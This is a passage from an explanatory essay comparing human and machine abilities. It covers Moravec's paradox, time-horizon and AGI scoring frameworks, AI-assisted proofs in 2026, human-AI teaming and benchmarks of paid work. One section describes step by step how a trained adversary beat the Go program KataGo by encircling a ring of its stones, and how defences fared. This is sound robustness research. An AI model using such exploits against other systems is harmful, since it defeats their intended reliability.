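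The rule would be weakened more if machines took over judgement tasks, which have no quick check, just as early. To some extent this has happened. Language models learned to translate and summarise by imitating large amounts of human writing, before developers made heavy use of checkable rewards. The success rates that Mertens and colleagues measured also rose, although workers, not a program, judged the results. The rule would also lose much of its value if training on mathematics made models improve just as fast at law or management. At present, the rule seems more useful for predicting which skills will improve fastest under reinforcement learning than which skills machines will acquire first.

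### Moravec's paradox

These rules all start from how engineers build machines, but the roboticist Hans Moravec started from how evolution shaped people in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that natural selection had refined our senses and movements over a very long time, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Arithmetic feels harder to us than walking or seeing because we are much worse at it.

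In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared growing computer performance to water rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had already covered the lowlands and reached the foothills, and he thought improving hardware would raise it over the peaks by about 2048. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, published on his website, Moravec (1998) estimated that chess computers had reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of the brain's processing power. He expected more ordinary skills to follow as computers became more powerful.

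Moravec was right about the tasks he placed in the foothills. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil 2024) estimates that a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, has about the same raw processing power as a brain. But machines have not taken over the tasks on his peaks all at once. Programs that hold a good conversation are now ordinary, while robots that can tidy an unfamiliar house are not. Computing power alone therefore does not determine the order in which machines take over tasks.

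Erdil also refines the evolutionary explanation. The human genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution cannot have set them one by one. It must have shaped the brain's general layout and methods of learning instead. It would have improved these most for very old skills that strongly affected survival and reproduction, which include sight and movement but not algebra. Machines should therefore catch up later on those skills, and earlier on recent ones for which they can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

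He suggests a way to predict which tasks will be easy to automate. If the best people are much better at a task than the average person with the same training, evolution has probably not perfected the human ability to do it. On this basis, he expected in December 2024 that software engineering, novel writing, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and much of the work of senior managers would be automated early. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later.

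Progress in programming and mathematics since then fits Erdil's forecast and the verifiability rule equally well. Tasks for which their predictions differ are more informative. Nobody can check a novel or a company strategy quickly, so the verifiability rule suggests that machines will be slow to master them, while Erdil expected fast progress. For tasks that need good eyesight but that a program can score, such as finding the right button on a screen, the rule suggests fast progress, while Erdil expected slow progress.

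### Has anyone tested the paradox?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) argues that nobody has tested the paradox properly. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for machines, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. Researchers have instead collected striking examples, and they rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering a lost script.

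Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 of each kind: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, hard only for people, and hard only for machines. Across all 400, whether a task is hard for people does not predict whether it is hard for machines. If you drop the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines. The paradox then appears to hold perfectly, but only because of which tasks you kept.

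Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Early reasoning programs worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, and he thinks reasoning about the real world may depend on the older abilities that Moravec contrasted with it. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until it improved dramatically around 2012. He warns that people who trust the paradox may be wrongly reassured that robots are far off.

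I think his objection defeats the general claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It does not defeat the narrower claim that, at a given time, machines lag further behind people in perception and movement than in calculation or text. We can test that narrower claim with the available evidence, though not on a representative sample of human work.

### Screens, cars and kitchens

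METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons at a 50% success rate across fields, using published results on nine benchmarks and a separate method for Tesla's driver-assistance software.

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
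| Self-driving (Tesla) | different method, not comparable | about 20 months |

Visual computer use, in which an agent works with menus, buttons and web pages as a person would, was about two years behind software tasks but improving at a similar rate. The size of this gap is uncertain because METR had only overall scores from the main benchmark, OSWorld, and had to assume that success falls with task length as it does for software tasks.

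Poor perception explains some of it. OSWorld found that 75% of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents did similarly badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying text instead of a screenshot, so perception cannot be the whole explanation.

Machines quickly closed the gap with people on OSWorld. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, its tasks typically took people under two minutes, and people scored about 73% when the best systems scored a little over 40%. On a revised version, Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The verifiability rule predicted this progress better than Moravec's paradox did, because programs can score the tasks automatically and agents can easily practise them, but the paradox still explains why computer use started so far behind.

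METR also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in a real home. The figure appears to rest on a single informal trial. A person standing in for a robot sent the model photographs of their flat and followed its instructions, which failed beyond recovery three times in a job that might take an experienced person seven minutes. If failures happen at a steady rate, that is one every 2.3 minutes, and the chance of getting through t minutes without one is e^(−t/2.3), which falls to 50% at about 1.6 minutes. Three failures are so few that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from half a minute to eight minutes.

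A person did all the pouring and carrying, so the trial tested eyesight and planning but not dexterity. Other people later repeated it in their own kitchens with newer models. One reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in six minutes with at most one mistake, while another found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 failed badly. The kitchens differed, and nobody gave a person the same test for comparison.

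Real household robots have to do the physical work as well. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms, such as by putting dishes in a sink, in homes that were not in their training data, though they did not always succeed. The BEHAVIOR Challenge later that year allowed a more systematic comparison on 50 household tasks in a simulated home. The winning team scored about 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. To provide training examples, people had already completed these tasks by steering the same simulated robot by remote control, so the robot's body was capable of them and the main obstacle was controlling it.

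## Scoring machines against a profile of human abilities

Lists of tasks go out of date, and most rules for predicting which tasks machines will take over next have also gone out of date. Some researchers therefore test machines on abilities that psychologists have identified in people and that people use across many tasks, such as reasoning and memory. They score a machine on each ability and compare its profile of scores with a human profile. If they have chosen the right abilities, the machine's profile should indicate how well it will do on untested tasks.

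### Ten areas of ability

The best-known list of human abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people who are good at repeating lists of numbers also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises CHC as a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom.

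In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues used the CHC model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They adapted human tests in ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. They left out physical abilities such as touch and control of movement because they wanted to measure only the mind. They then scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

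| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means learning something new and still knowing it later. The tests include remembering someone's name from the day before or a shopping list from an earlier conversation. Developers can work around this weakness by having a model reread all the earlier material each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds on days or weeks of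 experience.

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the 57% describes a model that is now more than a year old. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area, including calculus. Many educated adults would fall short of that, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean it had 57% of a typical person's abilities. Because the definition describes kinds of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, two careful graders could reach different totals.

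The total also depends heavily on the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological model but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A system with full marks for every mental ability and none for sensing and movement would score 50% on that scale. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a lack of motor skills would not lower its score.

### Percentiles and levels

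In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed levels of AGI based on how many people a system outperforms. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. According to *AGI Defined*, a news summary of the proposal, the team classed the large models of the time as "emerging" AGI, a level below competent.

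*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a testing procedure. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including some that the table above does not list separately, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). For each faculty, testers give the machine and a large sample of adults the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The machine's score is the percentage of people it outperforms.

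A machine's score also depends on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas the 2023 levels compare machines with adults who have the relevant skill. A machine that writes better than half of skilled writers would probably outperform far more than half of all adults.

Outperforming the median in all ten faculties is also a standard most people would not meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it (½ to the tenth power). The actual share would be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a better profile than most people.

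So far, this is a plan for measurement. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still lacking. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to build the missing tests.

The OECD relied on expert judgement instead. Over five years, more than 50 specialists developed its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine scales with five levels each. The scales include manipulation and robotic intelligence, so unlike the other two profiles, they rate physical skill separately. The indicators are still in beta. The OECD says a level covers what systems can do "accurately and consistently", which is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time. A follow-up OECD paper (2026) compares the indicators with what different occupations require, and Digital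 Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that it includes an index of the gap between the two.

### Can one ability make up for another?

Anyone who turns a profile into a single score has to decide how much a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose two systems have these scores out of 100:

| | Reading | Reasoning | Vision | Memory | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
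|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 52 | 10 |
| System B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

System A scores much higher than System B on the mean and slightly higher on the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. System B has the higher minimum. If A's memory score fell from 10 to 5, its mean would fall only slightly, to 69, but its geometric mean would drop to 44, below B's.

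With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points in one ability make up for ten fewer in any other. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. Losing five points from a low score therefore reduces the overall score more than losing five from a high one, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. If the overall score is the minimum, it equals the lowest score, and strengths in other abilities never make up for that weakness.

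Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the mean overstates how general current models are. He calculates a mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total, but a geometric mean of only 16%. The geometric mean should be zero because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but Fourati replaced that zero with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times larger would have given a result of about 31%.

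Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over a range of means, from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to low scores than the geometric mean. GPT-5 gets 24% on it and GPT-4 gets 7%. Fourati points out that 24% is closer to the scores of about 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support for his measure, because ARC-AGI-2 measures something different and there is no reason to expect the percentages to match.

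The right way to average the scores depends on what the average is for. Someone with a poor memory can often manage by taking notes, but an editor who reads badly cannot make up for it with good arithmetic. Knowing which abilities a task requires therefore helps to predict how a machine will do at it. System A would be better than B at a job that doesn't use memory, but might be hopeless at one that depends on it.

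### Matching abilities to demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate tasks and machines on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that makes no such demand, to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

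A language model, GPT-4o, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a consensus. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers then measured each model's ability on a given scale as follows:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than this one.
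2. Work out how often the model succeeds at each level of demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the testers had included 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, that percentage would have fallen below 40%, but the ability score would still have been 4.3.

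In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because the task requires 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. This works like the minimum in the table above, except that it ignores abilities the task doesn't need. For their actual predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. These predictors were especially good on kinds of tasks absent from their training data, where they clearly outperformed predictors that worked directly from the text of the questions.

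The scale for a task's length prevents the common mistake of treating unreliability as an inability to do harder tasks. If a model gets 95% of simple sums right, it will pass a test that requires ten correct sums in a row only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Someone who saw only the 60% might wrongly conclude that the model could not do harder arithmetic.

The method has so far covered only text, and few of the questions tested social or spatial skills. Its success at predicting answers to benchmark questions doesn't show that it would work for jobs that take days.

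### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Epoch AI takes the opposite approach and gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Researchers use it to judge whether progress is speeding up, because most benchmarks become too easy within months or years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on its capability C minus the benchmark's difficulty D:

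score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. With a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 2 would score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1.5 and 27% on one of difficulty 2.5.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both tests. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The ECI uses the same approach but rescales the numbers and adds new results as they come in.

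Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

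### Where people fall on the scale

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the scale by treating each group as a model. It took the groups' scores from published studies and refitted the formula, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.81.

| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Experts in the subject | 2.54 |
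| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

By these estimates, the best models overtook average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. A reader objected that people in all three groups are still employable. The Lab replied that its claim was about well-defined technical questions under test conditions, not about the ability to replace anyone at work.

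Even within those limits, the estimates rest on very little data, since most groups have only two to four scores. One score for skilled generalists comes from a single computer science student who took a mathematics test. The only two scores listed for top performers come from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a top player on GeoBench. Testing conditions also varied, with some scores coming from paid crowd workers and others from teams of mathematicians with internet access.

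To get this ranking, the Lab also had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, average people ranked above experts, because the formula treats a benchmark as difficult if AI models do badly on it. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that were long hard for machines, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. When the Lab estimated some of the missing scores, most expert groups moved back above average people. Better data might therefore solve part of the problem, but a single scale works poorly if different tasks are difficult for people and for machines.

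### Uneven profiles

Machines often do well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder, a pattern researchers call a jagged or uneven capability profile. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. People who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, so we can learn a fair amount about someone from a single intelligence score. An employer can safely assume that an applicant who can solve advanced chemistry problems also understands what happens when someone drops a glass, but the same assumption about a machine may be wrong.

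A high total can therefore hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. GPT-5 scored zero in one area, compared with four for GPT-4, but its scores still ranged from 0 to 10.

Whether a profile looks uneven also depends on whose abilities define the scale. These researchers chose areas in which people vary and set full marks by human standards. On a scale designed around machines, people would look uneven too, because they easily remember yesterday's conversation but struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers.

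### Do human tests measure the same abilities in machines?

A test that works for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Psychologists test working memory by asking people to repeat a string of digits, because most people have to concentrate to hold more than a few in mind. A language model still has the digits in its input and can copy them. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative for AI, although together they make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. A model may also have seen the test questions during training, so a good score may show only that it remembers the answers.

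Defenders of the approach have partial answers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and using new ones to catch memorised answers. Burnell and colleagues want private questions in several formats, and they care what a system can accomplish, not whether it does so as a person would. That focus is reasonable for measuring the overlap, but it makes the role of tools harder to settle. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, although they admit that a history test would then measure how well the system searches the internet, not what it remembers.

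Supporters also point to the century of research behind the CHC model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this is an advantage because psychologists settled on the list of abilities independently of the debate about AI, so nobody can quietly drop an area after a model fails it. But the paper distinguishes the origin of the list from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and the research on people does not support those decisions.

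Scoring machines this way also doesn't show that they have the same abilities as people. Psychologists found the CHC abilities by studying which test scores correlate across people. Zhou and colleagues note that when researchers applied similar statistics to language models, the abilities they found changed within a few months as new models appeared. A low score for "reasoning" may therefore have different consequences for a machine than for a person.

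The best way to answer the objection is to check whether the scores predict how machines do on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues have done this for benchmark questions. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how a weakness in each of their ten faculties affects real work.

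## What machines can do that people cannot

Profiles built from human tests stop at the top of the human range, so they reveal little about tasks that only machines can do. People could do many of these tasks if they had far more time or helpers. On others, every person and team that tried has failed.

### Too much work for people

People could search billions of web pages if they had enough time, but they cannot do it in a second. A laptop can do a billion additions in about a second. A clerk who needed ten seconds for each would get the same answers, but only after about 1,400 years of full-time work. Developers can also get more work done in the same time by running thousands of copies of a trained model at once, whereas every new accountant has to study for years.

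Computers also store text exactly, and language models learn from more of it than anyone could read. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly ten trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 200,000 years to finish.

A large enough team could divide up many of these tasks, but some work is hard to divide. If a million people each read a small part of the world's mathematics, perhaps none of them would notice that a method from one field solves a problem in another, while a model that has learned from both fields might. Broad reading can therefore lead to new results. So can search, in which a program tries huge numbers of possibilities and keeps the best. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play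 about 219,000.

### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics produced many of the clearest examples in 2026, partly because a program can check a proof. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture says that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test, another set of polynomials can undo it. People had failed for decades to find a counterexample, though checking one takes only routine algebra.

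In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. HotNews.ro's *Dispută în lumea matematicii* reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved 377 problems. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all the Lean proofs and finding them internally consistent, though he did not claim to understand them. The number of problems the model solved is still unconfirmed, because his check doesn't show that each formal statement matches the problem it is supposed to solve, and it doesn't cover the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which OpenAI warned could contain errors.

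The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals zero), apart from the negative even integers, is a complex number with real part 1/2. The zeros determine how prime numbers are spread along the number line.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof needs a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the series had to be. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea as a conflict between divisibility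 and size. For example, a whole number divisible by a million must be zero or at least a million in size. The proof constructs objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large, which leads to the bounds it needs.

### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. Mathematicians could check the code without following the argument, but they had to rule out three kinds of error.

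| Possible error | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code proves a different statement | Two tools compared its theorem with the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics | Exact match |
| It relies on a hidden assumption | Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo listed the axioms it uses | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checking program has a bug | Volunteers ran several checkers written in different programming languages | All accepted the proof |

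The comparison of statements and many of the checker runs come from *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also checked a broader version of the hypothesis that the communities' certificate does not mention. He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the programs that accepted the proof were ordinary proof checkers, and other people got the same result. One critic's claim to have found a fatal flaw spread widely online, but Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that experts think the proof has held up.

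The evidence that the hypothesis is true is therefore very strong, but as of early December, nobody had published a complete proof that people could follow. Rubinstein's 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out a bound it needs. Root.cz mentions two accounts of more than 1,000 pages each, written largely with AI, which nobody has fully reviewed.

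The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that an argument nobody understands is not a proof, because a proof should be something people can share and learn from. Whether they are right about the word matters less if we treat establishing a result and explaining it as separate tasks. Alpöge and Claude have almost certainly established that the hypothesis is true, but they have not yet explained to other mathematicians why.

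### Was it a machine-only task?

People had lacked the argument for the proof rather than the time to write it down. The original proof is 17 million lines long and would take one person about 680 years to write at 100 lines a day. But on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take about three years at the same rate.

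It is less clear that the machine could have found the argument alone. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had produced a new result about the zeta function. The November proof began with an approach Alpöge chose. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not mastered the parts it worked out. We have only his account of who did what, so the safest description is that a person and a machine together proved something that neither was known to be able to prove alone.

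People may also be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a competing proof by Alessandro Masullo, who Vakil says worked without AI. Several people then used AI to find possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. If Masullo can fix them, proving the hypothesis will belong in the overlap between human and machine capabilities.

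### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

A machine can outplay every person in normal games and still lose badly to someone who knows its weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary's main attack works as follows:

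1. It builds a small group of stones in KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it with a ring.
2. It gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo fails to notice that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it.
4. The adversary captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

The adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined about ten million positions before each move. Yet ordinary amateurs could beat the adversary. Its strategy was simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

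KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Train KataGo on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Alternate between training the adversary and training KataGo | 81% |
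| Use a different type of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences worked against the original attack, but the new adversaries found other attacks, mostly variations on the ring. The third result suggests that the design of KataGo's network is not the only cause of the weakness. Go should be easy to defend, since its rules are fixed and developers can generate unlimited practice games. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a machine is reliable when someone is looking for its mistakes.

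### When a pair beats both partners

An amateur who knew about the ring could watch KataGo's games and intervene in time. The pair would be stronger than either alone, because KataGo plays better than the amateur in almost every position and the amateur can recognise the exception. More generally, a pair can do better than both partners by choosing between their answers only if the partners make different mistakes and someone can tell often enough which answer to trust.

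Suppose a machine diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor diagnoses 80 correctly, as follows:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Machine wrong** | 8 | 2 |

If the doctor always knew whose answer to trust, the pair would get 98 right. If she tossed a coin in the 26 cases where they disagreed, the pair would get about 85 right, fewer than the 90 the machine gets alone. To beat the machine, she has to choose correctly in at least 19 of those 26 cases. If she had been wrong about every patient the machine got wrong, the pair could not have got more than 90 right, however she chose.

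Partners can also build on each other's ideas, as Alpöge and Claude did. They still need a way to recognise a good result, and Alpöge and Claude relied mostly on Lean for this. So Alpöge did not have to judge whether Claude's steps were correct, including those he did not understand.

Most pairs in experiments have had no such checker. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better partner alone. Pairs tended to beat both partners when the person was better than the machine, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. Pairs also did better at creating content than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results were about creating content.

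Those experiments mostly tested older systems, but a trial with GPT-4 found a similar problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it made little use of good advice.

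### Counting the same evidence twice

Doctors can also go wrong by trusting advice too much. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model how this depends on the overlap in what the two parties know. They define the value of some information, v, as how much it could reduce the expected cost of mistakes if someone used it perfectly. If H is what the person knows and A is the AI's advice, the most that the advice can add is

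v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The actual benefit is this amount minus a penalty for using the advice badly. If the penalty is larger, the person would do better without the advice.

The model focuses on one cause of the penalty: people treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it rests on facts they already know. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not. A scan triples the odds of disease, but the doctor's examination divides them by five. The odds are then 3 to 5, or about 38%. The AI has seen only the scan, so it reports odds of 3 to 1. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, she triples the odds again, to 9 to 5, or about 64%. She now thinks the patient probably has the disease, although the AI told her nothing new.

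Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. The best arrangement depends on this share and on how capable the AI is.

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI, then AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with AI, then AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then AI alone |

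In this model, the AI alone eventually does best at every level of overlap, as long as people do not get better at using its advice. Chess has followed a similar course. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. Today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves.

The model is theoretical, and real doctors make other mistakes, such as ignoring good advice. But it suggests a practical remedy for double counting. If the doctor asks which test results the AI has already used and allows for them correctly, the AI's advice can no longer make her decisions worse on average.

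## Testing machines on samples of paid work

A machine can do well on tests of separate abilities, or help to prove a famous theorem, and still be unable to do a job that someone would pay for. Since 2025, four groups of researchers have tested this more directly with samples of work that people do for a living:

- GDPval, from OpenAI, contains tasks from 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital.
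- The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains whole freelance projects.
- Agents' Last Exam, led by the University of California, Berkeley, contains professional computer work that a program can mark.
- The Epoch Automation Reports contain tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly.

Scores differ widely from test to test, even for the same machine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on Epoch's tasks but completed only about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

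### How the researchers chose the work

To build *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations with the highest total earnings and whose O*NET tasks are at least 60% digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. The published results cover 220 of the tasks.

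For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from a market instead of a list of occupations, buying most of their projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork who had already done the work. The final set has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The researchers left out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

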